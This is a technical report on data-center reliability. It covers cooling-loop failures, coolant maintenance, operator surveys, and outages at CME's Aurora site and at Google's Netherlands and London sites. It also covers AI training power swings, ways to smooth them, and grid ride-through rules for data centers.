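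Both Binghamton pumps ran all the time, so when one stopped, the other was already moving coolant. Running both uses extra electricity. Two pumps side by side can save that energy, but then the control system has to start the second pump and operate valves to bypass the broken one. Before a CDU goes into service, operators can simulate the failure of one pump and watch how the other responds, which is one of the commissioning tests that ASME's *Critical Cool Down* describes.

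Spare pumps do not protect against common-cause failures. All the pumps on a loop circulate the same coolant through the same pipes, and if one controller sets the speed of every pump, a fault or an intruder could stop them all.

### Reducing the load automatically

If the cooling fails, the remaining option is to produce less heat. Throttling does this automatically, but only once a chip is hot. Alkharabsheh and colleagues removed the load from a server after the coolant stopped, and its processor stayed within safe limits without any flow.

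Moving the work elsewhere takes longer. Puvvadi and colleagues moved virtual machines, which are self-contained software copies of a computer, off the failing rack. When moved all at once, each took 3 to 19 minutes because they competed for the network and disks. When moved four at a time, each took 11 to 37 seconds. At that rate, moving all 94 virtual machines would take roughly 4 to 15 minutes, which is fast enough for the half-hour available after a loss of the building's water, but not for the 35 seconds available after a loss of flow.

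Those virtual machines had 4 gigabytes of memory each, a tiny fraction of what an AI server has. A training job cannot move out of a rack in seconds either, so the practical response to a loss of coolant flow is to pause the accelerators immediately. After a loss of heat rejection, a buffer tank may leave enough time to save a checkpoint before pausing.

The signal that triggers the reduction also has to be fast. Sunkara (2026), in *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers*, estimates that ordinary cooling controls take 30 to 50 seconds to react to a rise in temperature. A flow sensor can detect a stopped pump much sooner. Sunkara proposes that the scheduler notify the cooling system before a new job starts, so that extra coolant is already flowing when the heat arrives. In simulations, this reduced the time racks spent above the throttling temperature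 by 56 percent and increased pumping effort by 25 percent. But without the advance notice, the simulated racks were too hot 45 percent of the time, which no operator would tolerate, so the benefit in a well-run data center is probably much smaller. Advance notice of new jobs also doesn't help when a pump fails unexpectedly.

### Detecting and isolating leaks

A leak can damage electronics and drain the loop until the pumps no longer have enough coolant. Automatic shut-off valves limit the damage, but closing them stops the flow to every rack behind them. The control system therefore has to cut power to those racks at the same moment, or the chips will overheat within seconds. A false alarm from a moisture sensor would shut down healthy racks, which is a reason to require a second signal, such as falling pressure, before closing the valves.

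In *Smart IoT-Based Leak Forecasting and Detection for Energy-Efficient Liquid Cooling*, Sunkara and Konakanchi (2025) trained software to recognize leaks from pressure, flow, humidity and temperature. It scored 96.5 percent on a measure that combines missed leaks and false alarms. All of the data was synthetic, and the simulated leaks always raised the humidity and lowered the pressure, so the software learned a pattern that the researchers had built into the data. They simulated only gradual seal failures, and they warn that results would be worse on a real rack.

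Sunkara and Konakanchi also cite an industry figure of three to five leaks a year per 100 racks. At that rate, a site with 40,000 GPUs in 72-GPU racks would have 17 to 28 leaks a year, and detecting and isolating them would be routine work. The figure may not apply to the newest racks.

Some operators avoid water damage by using a coolant that does not conduct electricity. Davis and Bizo point out that such liquids hold less heat than water, which shortens the ride-through time when a pump fails. Those that boil on the chip can be an exception, because they may keep boiling for a while without a pump.

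### Keeping the coolant clean

The channels in a cold plate are very narrow, so particles, corrosion or bacterial growth can block them. Filters catch particles, and additives in the coolant slow corrosion. Most systems use water with about 25 percent propylene glycol.

StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 Flags Four Ways Direct-to-Chip Cooling Loops Go Wrong* summarizes a bulletin from May 2026 on problems that installers can miss and that show up as damage months later:

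- The wrong share of glycol changes how easily the coolant flows and how much heat it carries.
- Trapped air reduces cooling and damages pumps. Some of it leaves the liquid only when the loop gets hot, so the problem can appear weeks after startup.
- Welding and grinding strip the protective film from stainless steel. Iron then gets into the coolant and clogs the cold plates, and one untreated part can endanger the whole system.
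- Too much pressure, for example while filling the loop, can damage the servers.

Filters address only part of this, because they do not remove air or correct the glycol content, and a clogged filter reduces the flow. Mixing coolants is another risk because, according to Seter and colleagues, nobody knows whether two glycol coolants with different additives are safe together. Operators may end up with a mixture anyway, since glycol was in short supply and some racks arrive already filled. Removing the air from a new system can take days or weeks, and builders in a hurry skip steps.

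Poor coolant weakens the other protections. A partly blocked cold plate makes the chip run hotter, so it is already closer to its temperature limit when a pump fails. If the processor in the 2017 experiment had started 10 °C hotter, it would have throttled after about 14 seconds instead of 23. Spare pumps do not help, because they push the same dirty coolant through the same channels.

### Google's 99.999 percent

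Google has the longest published record of liquid cooling at scale. *Evolution of Google's IT Liquid Cooling* (Padilla and Iyengar, 2025) reports that the company's liquid-cooled fleet has had 99.999 percent uptime every year since 2020. By the end of 2024, that fleet had a capacity of about one gigawatt.

Each Google CDU contains six modules, and five can carry the full load. Each module has its own pump, heat exchanger and strainers, and technicians can disconnect it for repair while the others run. A UPS backs up the CDU. Google also tests for leaks, removes air before use, filters the coolant, and monitors it for corrosion and bacterial growth.

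An uptime of 99.999 percent allows about five minutes of downtime a year. If the modules fail independently, Google's design can achieve this even if each is down for seven hours a year, because two would rarely be down together. If 5 percent of each module's downtime came from causes that disable all six, the CDU would be down for about 26 minutes a year. If the figure measures cooling outages, Google must have either very reliable modules or very few shared failures. The CDU has shared parts, including a controller and an expansion tank, and Padilla and Iyengar mention no spares for them.

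But it is unclear what the figure measures. One of their slides gives it for the fleet and another for racks, at about 20 data centers. Neither specifies whether planned maintenance counts as downtime, or whether a throttling rack counts as up. ASHRAE's project will count throttling as a failure. Average uptime of 99.999 percent would also allow a large outage, such as 100 racks in a fleet of 10,000 being down for almost nine hours once a year.

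Google's record is still good evidence that liquid cooling can be very reliable when one company designs the chips, racks and CDUs together and maintains them carefully. It is weaker evidence of how reliable liquid cooling would be for a new operator who buys the parts from several suppliers. NTT, which runs data centers for other companies, told DCD that it had had no major failures with nearly 200 megawatts of liquid cooling (DCD's *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking*), but did not define a major failure. Google's figure also comes largely from hardware older than the one-megawatt racks it is now designing CDUs for.

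## Surveys of operators and reports of cooling outages

Analysts have to rely on what operators tell them to learn why cooling fails in working data centers, because in laboratory experiments researchers switch the pumps off themselves. Uptime Institute surveys operators every year, and there are detailed accounts of a few large outages.

### What Uptime asked and who answered

In spring 2025, Uptime asked operators for the "primary cause" of their data center's "most recent impactful incident or outage". Donnellan and colleagues report that 45 percent of the 96 who answered blamed power and 14 percent (about 13 outages) blamed cooling. Even if Uptime had picked its respondents at random, the true share for cooling could be anywhere from about 7 to 21 percent.

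Far more than 96 operators took part. Of the 754 who told Uptime whether they had had an outage in the past three years, half said yes, and 28 percent of those rated their worst outage as at least significant. That is about 106 people, so Uptime probably asked only them for a cause. If so, the percentages apply only to the more serious outages.

A year later, power accounted for 56 percent of 85 outages, according to *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* by Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026). With samples this small, the 11-point rise could easily be due to chance. The Uptime team suspects that 2025 was an unusually low year.

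Uptime's respondents also choose whether to take part, rather than being sampled at random, and they answer anonymously. Operators who take reliability seriously may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire, but so may those who have just had a bad outage, so it is hard to tell which way the results are biased.

Respondents also have to name a single cause. Uptime does not count the grid as a cause, because it expects a resilient site to have its own power. When a grid fault stops the chillers, as happened to Google in 2026, the operator has to report either power or cooling as the cause. Cooling therefore probably plays a part in more than 14 percent of serious outages.

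The best-known figure on human error comes from a second survey, in February and March 2026. Uptime asked how far human error had contributed to any significant, serious or severe outage in the past three years. Of 220 respondents, 92 percent said it had contributed, and they split almost evenly between calling its contribution minor, moderate and major. Donnellan and colleagues present this as a finding about each respondent's most recent outage, but the question covered any such outage in three years. An operator with four outages, only one of which involved human error, would count toward the 92 percent, so the share of outages that involve human error could be much lower.

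Most of these answers concern conventional data centers. Donnellan and colleagues write that AI sites are not yet a focus of their analysis because most opened recently and their designs vary. They add that the causes of failures at these sites are not well understood. In the July 2026 survey, 76 percent of respondents had no rack drawing 30 kilowatts or more, while NVIDIA's 2024 rack draws four times that much. More than a quarter worked in buildings over 15 years old. Cooling may cause a larger share of outages at AI sites, where chips overheat within seconds when cooling stops, although new buildings also avoid the faults of aging equipment.

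The surveys are better at showing trends, because Uptime repeats the same questions. The share of operators reporting an outage in the previous three years fell from 74 percent in 2020 to 47 percent in 2026. Some of that improvement comes from newer, better-run data centers joining the sample. However, DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* cites a register of energy incidents. The number of incidents can rise while the share of operators reporting outages falls, because the number of data centers is growing quickly.

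### How CME's markets lost their cooling

CME Group runs one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. Its computers are in Aurora, near Chicago, in a data center that it sold to the operator CyrusOne in 2016 and now rents. Bloomberg reporters saw a confidential report on the November 2025 outage there, and Carrier Management (2025) published their account.

On the day before Thanksgiving, staff and contractors at Aurora switched the cooling towers to cold-weather mode, which includes draining water that might freeze. ACHR News' *Unstable Transitions in HVAC Chiller Rotation Part II* describes a building where only one of three towers has a heater for its water, and the other two stay empty all winter. CyrusOne said the cooling system at Aurora was overloaded because the workers did not follow the standard procedure for draining the towers, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center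 Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025).

None of these accounts explains the physical cause. Water left in the wrong place could have frozen and blocked the flow, or the workers may have taken too many towers out of service, leaving too few to remove the heat.

CyrusOne first told clients about the problem at 4:19 a.m. on Thanksgiving Day, according to Bloomberg Law's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME says the first repairs made the problem worse and caused several chillers to fail. The temperature inside passed 38 °C, although it was freezing outside. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports that CME told its clients at 8:41 that evening that it had halted its futures and options markets. That was more than 16 hours after the first warning. The 12 hours in Bloomberg's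 headline seem to end when evening trading opened, before the halt.

The markets stayed closed for more than ten hours, although the building had electricity throughout. CyrusOne restarted several chillers at reduced capacity and brought in temporary cooling equipment. By Sunday it had also added backup cooling capacity, according to Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025).

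### Why spare chillers did not help

The building had enough chillers. Inflect, an online directory of data centers, lists eight, with a combined capacity of about 15 megawatts, and eight main pumps. But water-cooled chillers need the towers to cool the water that carries their heat away.

If the towers cannot keep up, the water gets warmer until the chillers shut down, as they did in Wild's Sydney example. A spare chiller would receive the same warm water and shut down too. The site can cool its halls without chillers when it is below −1 °C outside, but that usually depends on the towers as well.

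This explanation assumes that the failed chillers shared tower water. CyrusOne's *CHI1 CHI4 Chicago Aurora* (2022), a sales brochure, lists cooling towers for the building but does not show how the pipes connect. The workers' mistake may itself have been a common cause, if they prepared every tower in the same wrong way. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* includes operating procedures among the things that can defeat the redundancy of N+1 chillers.

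Using a different kind of cooling equipment offers more protection. According to CyrusOne's *CHI2 Chicago Aurora*, the second building on the campus has air-cooled chillers, which do not need cooling towers. But air-cooled chillers can fail in severe cold. In January 2024, when it was −22 °C in Chicago, another operator lost six chillers at once, according to engineers on a network operators' mailing list. Two of its other halls in the same building had no failures. *"Hypothetical" Datacenter Overheating* (Beecher, 2024) quotes the operator's explanation that one hall had a different type of cooling unit and the other had water-cooled chillers indoors, away from the cold air.

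A mailing list is weak evidence, and neither operator has published a full technical account. Still, water-cooled chillers failed in one case and air-cooled chillers in the other, so a site with both kinds would probably have kept some cooling each time. Such a site would need two sets of spare parts and technicians who understand both systems.

### Google's 15-hour outage in the Netherlands

Google Cloud (2026) published a much fuller account of a July 2026 outage at a data center that another company runs in the Netherlands. The table lists the main events in local time.

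| Time on 16 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:24 a.m. | The grid voltage drops for 3 milliseconds. One backup power system fails and the chilled-water pumps stop. |
| 1:32 a.m. | A monitoring system for storage equipment reports high temperatures. |
| 1:37 a.m. | One row of servers loses all power. |
| 2:05 a.m. | Network switches pass 60 °C. |
| 2:44 a.m. | Google's engineers receive an alert about the temperature of the hall. |
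| 3:29 a.m. | The hall reaches 44 °C, above the safe limit for the machines. |
| 4:55 a.m. | Engineers finish shutting down every machine they can still reach. |
| 6:05 a.m. | Cooling is fully back. |
| 7:40 a.m. | A technician arrives to restart the equipment that gives engineers remote access. |
| 4:34 p.m. | The outage officially ends after 14 hours and 55 minutes. |

The voltage drop tripped the breakers on both of the site's grid feeds, A and B. Each feed had a backup system in which a heavy rotor keeps generating electricity until a diesel engine takes over. The system for feed B worked, but electrical faults stopped the one for feed A. Automatic switches then moved three rows of servers from A to B. The third row overloaded a protective breaker and lost power. Google traced the overload to a mismatch in how the row's load had been set up, which it was still investigating.

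The same voltage drop also caused a separate cooling failure. It disabled the chiller controller, which should have signaled the water pumps to restart. The chillers still had power but shut down because no water was flowing through them. The backup cooling source was unavailable because of construction work. Staff eventually restored the cooling by switching the pumps from automatic to manual control, and then connected a portable UPS to the controllers.

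A 3-millisecond disturbance disabled the cooling for 4 hours and 41 minutes because a controller had no adequate backup power. Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) reported a similar failure, in which the loss of one UPS stopped all three sets of chillers and water pumps. Its engineers did not yet know why all three had stopped. Batteries for the pumps are therefore not enough if the controls can fail at the same time.

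About 70 percent of Google's outage came after the cooling had returned. Engineers had to restart the network, then the storage, then the customers' servers, and the last reboot began more than nine hours after the cooling recovered. According to Google's timeline, some customers waited until 5:42 p.m., an hour after the outage officially ended. Restarting the systems faster could therefore have saved more time than repairing the cooling faster.

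The hall, which housed rented servers and storage, took about two hours to reach 44 °C. Operators of a liquid-cooled AI hall would have had far less time to react.

### Heat and water

A heat wave can use up a site's spare cooling before anything breaks. For example, a hall that needs four outdoor coolers might have five. If the heat cuts each cooler's capacity by 20 percent, the five together provide only as much cooling as four normally would. If one then breaks down, the hall has a fifth less cooling than it needs.

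Something like this may have happened to Google in London on 19 July 2022, during a record heat wave. ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures* reports that several redundant cooling systems failed at the same time, and that the company blamed the combination of these failures and extraordinary outdoor heat. Engineers noticed the problem at about 2:20 p.m. and tried to repair the cooling. At 6 p.m., with the temperature outside still above 35 °C, they shut down the affected part of the data center. Behr's *Google Report Sheds Light on UK Data Centre Heatwave Outage* points out that Google did not explain why the systems failed, so the heat may have overwhelmed them or merely exposed an existing fault.

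In 2026, Queen Alexandra Hospital in Britain declared a critical incident when its data center's chillers failed during record heat, according to *Зона недоступности* (2026), from the Russian technology site ServerNews. Donnellan and colleagues, in their July survey, expect more data centers to be built in subtropical and desert regions. Yet only 55 percent of 310 operators in Uptime's resiliency survey include climate risk in their risk assessments, while 80 percent include electrical systems.

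Sites with cooling towers also need a continuous supply of water. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2,400 kilojoules of heat, so a site that removes 100 megawatts of heat entirely by evaporation uses about 3.6 million litres a day. A reserve of 1.8 million litres would keep the towers running for 12 hours after a water main breaks, but a drought can restrict the supply for much longer than any tank could last.

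There is little evidence on how often a lack of water stops a data center. More than half of the operators in the July survey now track their water use, but for sustainability reporting. Uptime's list of outage causes has no separate entry for water, so an operator who lost water would presumably choose "cooling". A site can avoid the risk with dry coolers, but it should size them for a heat wave and still have a spare.

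### Procedures, staffing and control of changes

CyrusOne's workers did not follow its written procedure for draining the cooling towers, which is a common kind of error. When Uptime asked 199 operators for the most common ways in which human error contributed to their outages, 59 percent chose staff not following procedures and 36 percent chose incorrect procedures. When staff do not follow procedures, having a second person confirm each step might help, as might controls that block unsafe combinations of settings. Writing more instructions would not help much.

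Industry executives quoted by Carrier Management blamed the Aurora outage on a lack of automatic controls that could override a human mistake. But in Google's outage, the automatic system stopped the pumps and people had to restart them by hand, so operators should not rely completely on such controls. They also need staff who know how to run the plant manually, including at night.

After its outage, CyrusOne put more engineers on site in cold weather and increased training. Extra staff would probably have helped Google too, since its outage began at 1:24 a.m. and the technician who restored remote access arrived more than six hours later. Google is now working to have more people available during major events. Hiring them may be difficult, because 53 percent of operators in the July survey had trouble finding qualified candidates, up from 46 percent a year earlier.

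CyrusOne also outsources the daily running of about 50 data centers to the property company Jones Lang LaSalle. Carrier Management reported that some potential tenants went elsewhere partly for that reason. One outage is not enough to show that outsourcing was to blame, and other operators have similar arrangements.

Change control means reviewing a change before anyone makes it, deciding how to check that it worked, and preparing a way to undo it. At Aurora, such a review could have required engineers not to make the switch just before a holiday, and to watch the water temperature for several hours afterward. In the Netherlands, the construction work had removed the backup cooling. A site in that position should have rented chillers ready or move important work elsewhere until the construction is finished.

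The evidence for these measures is mostly opinion. Of 382 operators in the resiliency survey, 47 percent named better processes among their most effective investments of the past three years, 47 percent named training and staffing, and 42 percent named upgrades to cooling equipment. Operators may overrate measures that they chose and paid for. In the July survey, 89 percent of those with an impactful outage said that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it, but that is easy to say in hindsight, and those three categories cover almost anything an operator does.

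### Maintenance and failover drills

Regular maintenance might have revealed the faulty electrical parts in Google's backup power system. But more maintenance is not automatically safer, because it also creates opportunities for mistakes. Donnellan and colleagues classify the CME outage as a procedural error during maintenance, and 16 percent of the operators they asked about human error mentioned how often maintenance takes place.

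A full-load failover drill tests the backup power, pumps, chillers and controls together. The operator cuts the grid supply while the servers draw their normal power, and checks that each system responds correctly. Before a hall opens, electric heaters can take the place of the servers.

Such a drill would probably have revealed the overloaded row at Google's site if it moved every row from feed A to feed B. It might have missed the controller fault, because a planned switch may not reproduce a 3-millisecond voltage drop. Engineers would have had to test the controller separately with a brief voltage dip. The drill could also have missed the faults in the backup power system if they developed after the last test.

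Drills are themselves risky. Cutting the power to Google's hall while the backup cooling was out of service could have caused the outage that the drill was meant to prevent. Operators can reduce the risk by first confirming that all the backups are available and then testing one section at a time. AI training sites can reduce it further by saving a checkpoint before the drill.

Uptime recommends regular testing but does not compare outage rates at sites with and without drills. The evidence for drills therefore comes from individual outages like this one. Google has promised monthly joint emergency drills for its storage service, which would train people to respond faster. The drills will not reveal an overloaded breaker unless they include switching real equipment.

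### Warning customers and reviewing incidents

An early warning is useful only if the customer acts on it. CME knew about the cooling problem most of a day before its markets stopped, and it had a backup site near New York. It stayed in Aurora because the information available when trading stopped suggested a short interruption, and because moving was complicated. A better warning would have included the worst plausible duration. CME could also have set in advance a temperature or length of outage at which it would move without further debate.

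Moving work is easier for a provider that already runs it in several places. Google Cloud (2026) reported that when a London facility lost outside power in October 2026, workloads moved to other zones and regions. The main disruption still lasted about six hours, and the move temporarily caused delays and errors across the region. In the Dutch outage, some services depended on a single data center. ServerNews relays criticism that customers often cannot find out which services have this dependence, although Google advises them to spread their work across zones.

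Companies also have to pass warnings between their teams. Storage equipment in the Dutch hall first reported high temperatures 8 minutes after the fault, but Google's engineers did not get their own temperature alert until 72 minutes later. Google plans earlier alerts and automatic shutdown for fast temperature rises. Engineers can easily test both by feeding a false temperature reading into the system and timing the response.

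Google found these gaps by reviewing the incident in detail, and its report gives a target month for each correction. Other operators can check their own chiller controllers for the same weakness. CyrusOne's analysis is confidential, so other operators know that the towers were drained incorrectly but not which step went wrong. Uptime's confidential incident database includes many near misses, so its members can learn from faults that never became outages.

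Reviews are hard to evaluate because the events they prevent can't be observed. The long decline in reported outages could reflect operators learning from past failures, but newer buildings and better equipment would explain it equally well. A more direct test would be to record whether operators finished the corrections they promised and whether the same fault recurred.

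## Measurements of power swings and grid disturbances

Ordinary monitoring can miss electrical disturbances that last less than a second. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site where the rack power supplies average their readings over one second. Faster instruments have shown that training jobs make a site's demand swing every few seconds, and that groups of data centers disconnect from the grid simultaneously when its voltage dips.

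### Why demand rises and falls together

In synchronous training, all the GPUs compute at once, drawing close to their maximum power, and then draw much less while they exchange gradients. *EasyRider* reports a drop of about 80 percent within milliseconds for NVIDIA's H100. Because the GPUs change power together, their swings add up, whereas the swings of GPUs running unrelated jobs would mostly cancel out. In a job with 50,000 H100s at 700 watts each, the GPUs' total power draw would fall from 35 megawatts to about 7 and climb back at every training step.

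In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA published a power recording from a large production job on H100 racks. Most of the variation was at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second). They report that such swings can reach tens of megawatts in one data center.

The frequency of the power swings matters because parts of the grid have natural frequencies at which small, regular pushes build up into large oscillations. Long transmission lines respond below 1 hertz, neighboring generators at about 1 to 2.5 hertz, and the shafts of large turbines from about 7 hertz. The recorded swings overlap mainly with the first two ranges. Choukse and colleagues illustrate the danger with a faulty power plant in Florida rather than a data center. In January 2019, the plant's output swung by about 200 megawatts,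 and the oscillations stopped only when operators disconnected it.

Grid recordings confirm that power swings from data centers reach the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of measurements by Dominion, the utility in Northern Virginia. Its engineers found a swing at 0.40 hertz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds, and at first mistook it for grid instability before tracing it to the rhythm of the computing work. Another oscillation, at almost 15 hertz, spread from an area full of data centers for about two hours. The owner traced it to the input circuits of its UPS units, so training is not the only cause of these disturbances.

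The effect on generators is less certain. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) simulates it on three test grids, but uses representative load patterns because real ones were not available.

Some utilities already limit how much a site's power draw can vary. Southern Company, in the southeastern United States, allows a site no more than 10 megawatts of variation at any frequency between 0.1 and 5 hertz, and no more than 2.5 megawatts between 5 and 55 hertz. If the 50,000 H100s spent equal time at high and low power, the main frequency component of their power swing would have an amplitude of about 18 megawatts, well over both limits.

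### Filling the dips with software

The quickest remedy for power swings is to give the GPUs filler arithmetic whenever training pauses. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that checks each GPU's activity every millisecond and starts multiplying matrices when activity drops. Firefly slowed training by less than 5 percent, but it occupied many processor cores, and a crash in Firefly could also crash the training job on the same GPU.

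Meta's version of the filler work runs all the time, so it does not need to detect pauses in training. It times its own instructions and, if they slow down, stops using that part of the chip so that training can use it. The filler work can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU. On a region-wide training job, it removed the power pulses completely and slowed applications by less than 3 percent. The site has about 83,000 GPUs, so a 3 percent slowdown would be equivalent to losing about 2,500 of them.

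Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a third program, which detects a pause by timing a tiny test task and reacts in about 5 milliseconds. Oracle shows the result only for a synthetic workload.

### Power limits in the accelerator

NVIDIA's GB200 can smooth its own power without a filler program. The operator sets the limits in advance:

1. When a job starts, the GPU raises its power at a fixed rate.
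2. During pauses, it burns enough power to stay above a fixed floor.
3. When the job ends, it stays at the floor for a set delay and then ramps down.

Choukse and colleagues tested a power floor of 65 percent of maximum on real GB200s, using an artificial load. They simulated a 90 percent floor on the H100 recording and found that it would use 10.5 percent more energy.

Even at the highest setting, the floor is 90 percent and brief peaks can reach 110 percent, so a 100-megawatt job could swing by 20 megawatts. A utility that allowed swings of only 10 megawatts would reject the job. The feature also wears out. Oracle gives it a life of one to two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues call the expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's usual five years, but neither source provides wear data.

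A power cap, a different setting, lowers the peaks but leaves the dips. Meta planned its site around 960 watts for a GPU that can draw 1,200, and later raised the cap to 1,020. Meta projected that cutting a GPU's power by 17 percent, from 1,200 watts to 1,000, would lower its performance by 5 percent. The power saved lets the site hold more GPUs. Caps also protect circuit breakers. When the load on a piece of power equipment gets within 3 percent of its limit, Meta's software gradually lowers the caps on the racks it supplies. The software has time to average power readings over seven seconds first, because a main switchboard takes about a minute to trip at a 15 percent overload.

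### Storing energy in racks or on site

Storage avoids most of the waste. A battery or capacitor charges when the GPUs pause and discharges when they resume, so the grid sees a nearly constant load. *EasyRider* proposes a rack power supply that turns the sudden 80 percent drop into a gradual change over tens of seconds. Choukse and colleagues also favor storage in the rack, because a large battery where power enters the site would leave all the equipment between it and the racks exposed to the swings. Their evidence for rack storage comes from a simulation.

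Smoothing the start and end of a job takes far more energy storage than smoothing the pauses. A 120-kilowatt rack has to store 96 kilojoules to absorb an 80 percent drop for one second, and 1,920 kilojoules to spread the final drop over 40 seconds. According to NVIDIA, power plants can take from one to 90 minutes to respond to the sudden rise in demand when a job starts. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend storage for the repeated dips and the GPU's own controls for the ramps at the start and end. NVIDIA's GB300 racks combine a power cap, energy storage and deliberate burning of power.

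| Remedy | Evidence | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's software | Measured on a region-wide training job | Under 3% of performance |
| Firefly | Tested on GPUs | Under 5% of performance |
| Oracle's software | Tested on a synthetic workload | "Minimal", with no figure |
| GPU floor at 65% | Tested on an artificial load | No figure |
| GPU floor at 90% | Simulated on a recorded waveform | 10.5% more energy |
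| Rack storage | Simulated | Extra equipment and space |

Wasting electricity is usually cheaper than slowing down the GPUs because, as Ardestani and colleagues note, buildings and accelerators cost far more than power. Using 10.5 percent more electricity costs more than a 3 percent slowdown only if electricity makes up over 29 percent of a site's total costs. The software also wastes energy, so the GPU's built-in power floor looks like the better choice if it lasts and does not slow real training jobs.

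### From battery to generator

Backup power has to respond much faster than a person can. The usual sequence is:

1. The grid voltage falls, and the UPS supplies the servers from its batteries. Some designs always pass the power through the UPS's converters and switch without a gap. Others normally bypass the converters to save energy and need a few milliseconds.
2. If the voltage recovers quickly, the UPS returns the servers to the grid.
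3. If it does not, the controls start the generators while the batteries carry the load.
4. A transfer switch disconnects the building from the grid and connects it to the generators, which also power the cooling.
5. Once the grid is stable, the building switches back. Generators usually have to run for 20 to 30 minutes first.

Any step in the switch to backup power can fail. Donnellan and colleagues asked 129 operators for the most common causes of their major power-related outages. The top answers were failures of the UPS (39 percent), transfer switches (34 percent) and generators (28 percent). In Google's 2026 outage in the Netherlands, a backup system stopped and a transfer overloaded a breaker. Even when the servers' batteries work, they can fail to prevent an outage if the coolant pumps have no battery backup.

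Shortages may be making the equipment less reliable. Some owners have bought used or substitute parts from suppliers with no track record in data centers. Donnellan and colleagues report that this is believed to have contributed to several failures, but they don't say how many.

When every step works, the servers never notice the disturbance. For the grid, though, a large customer has just vanished.

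### Virginia, July 2024

The best-documented case is in the *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in an area full of data centers and caused a permanent short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line and then, as designed, tried to reconnect it in case the fault had cleared. Each attempt caused another voltage dip.

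| Time after the first dip | Cause | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Arrester fails | 42 milliseconds |
| 0.5 seconds | Both ends reconnect | 66 milliseconds |
| 16 seconds | One end reconnects | 58 milliseconds |
| 21 seconds | The other end reconnects | 50 milliseconds |
| 76 seconds | First end tries again | 66 milliseconds |
| 82 seconds | Other end tries again | 59 milliseconds |

During the dips, which lasted a third of a second in total, the voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. Many data centers had controls that counted dips and moved the building to backup power after three within a minute. At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours because staff had to reconnect the buildings by hand. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of load, all of it from data centers. The utility did not disconnect any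 of it.

A sudden loss of demand leaves the grid with too much generation, so its frequency rises. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. The frequency reached 60.047 hertz instead of 60, and the voltage rose to 107 percent of normal before operators switched off equipment that supports it. Neither was dangerous, but operators plan for the sudden loss of a big power plant, not of this much demand, and NERC (2026) acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted such losses.

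### The larger event of July 2026

Some sites have since changed their settings, for example to count only dips that last longer than 100 milliseconds, or six cycles of the grid's current. None of the six dips in 2024 would have counted under that setting. But on 22 July 2026, a single fault in Northern Virginia caused about 3,800 megawatts of demand to disconnect, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. The first 2,970 megawatts disconnected when the line failed. Losing that demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. These two figures add up to slightly more than PJM's total. PJM rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes and reported no significant harm to the grid.

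The second wave is a reason to study sites together, since one data center disconnecting from the grid can trigger the next. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that no individual setting was wrong. Companies had copied the same designs from campus to campus, so the buildings all reacted alike, causing a common-cause failure on a regional scale.

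A data center can stay connected when its voltage drops sharply. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe a site of about 200 megawatts in the western United States that did so when the voltage at its main switchboard halved. Its current doubled to make up the difference. This is only one site, and Savalia warns that some existing equipment cannot do the same.

### New rules and tests

NERC issued recommendations in September 2025 and a stronger alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), the following May. Grid companies had to respond to the alert, but face no penalty for not carrying out its seven actions. One action is to install recorders that capture how data centers behave during faults. Another is to test new sites at full load, at no load and with the voltage 10 percent above and below normal, with the computers running. The 2024 dips cut the voltage by 60 to 75 percent, so a site could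 pass that test and still disconnect from the grid during a real fault.

Texas went further. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*, reported the state regulator's approval in July, and the rules took effect on 1 August. They set how long a site must stay connected:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | 0.15 seconds |
| 20–50% | 0.25 seconds |
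| 50–80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 80–90% | 2 seconds |

The Texas rule also requires a site to return to 90 percent of its earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Each 2024 dip was short enough that the rule would have required sites to stay connected. Repeated dips caused most of the 2024 loss, but Cheerla and Yogarathnam list no Texas provision on them. Draft rules in Ontario and the central United States do cover repeated dips. Ireland and Australia also brought rules into force in autumn 2026, both with a half-second recovery deadline.

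National rules in the United States are not yet in force. In July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported that the standards would apply to computing sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC's board adopted the first standards on 26 October. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reported that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to the commission in November. NERC's first standards do not specify which dips a site must withstand, and PJM expects those requirements in 2027.

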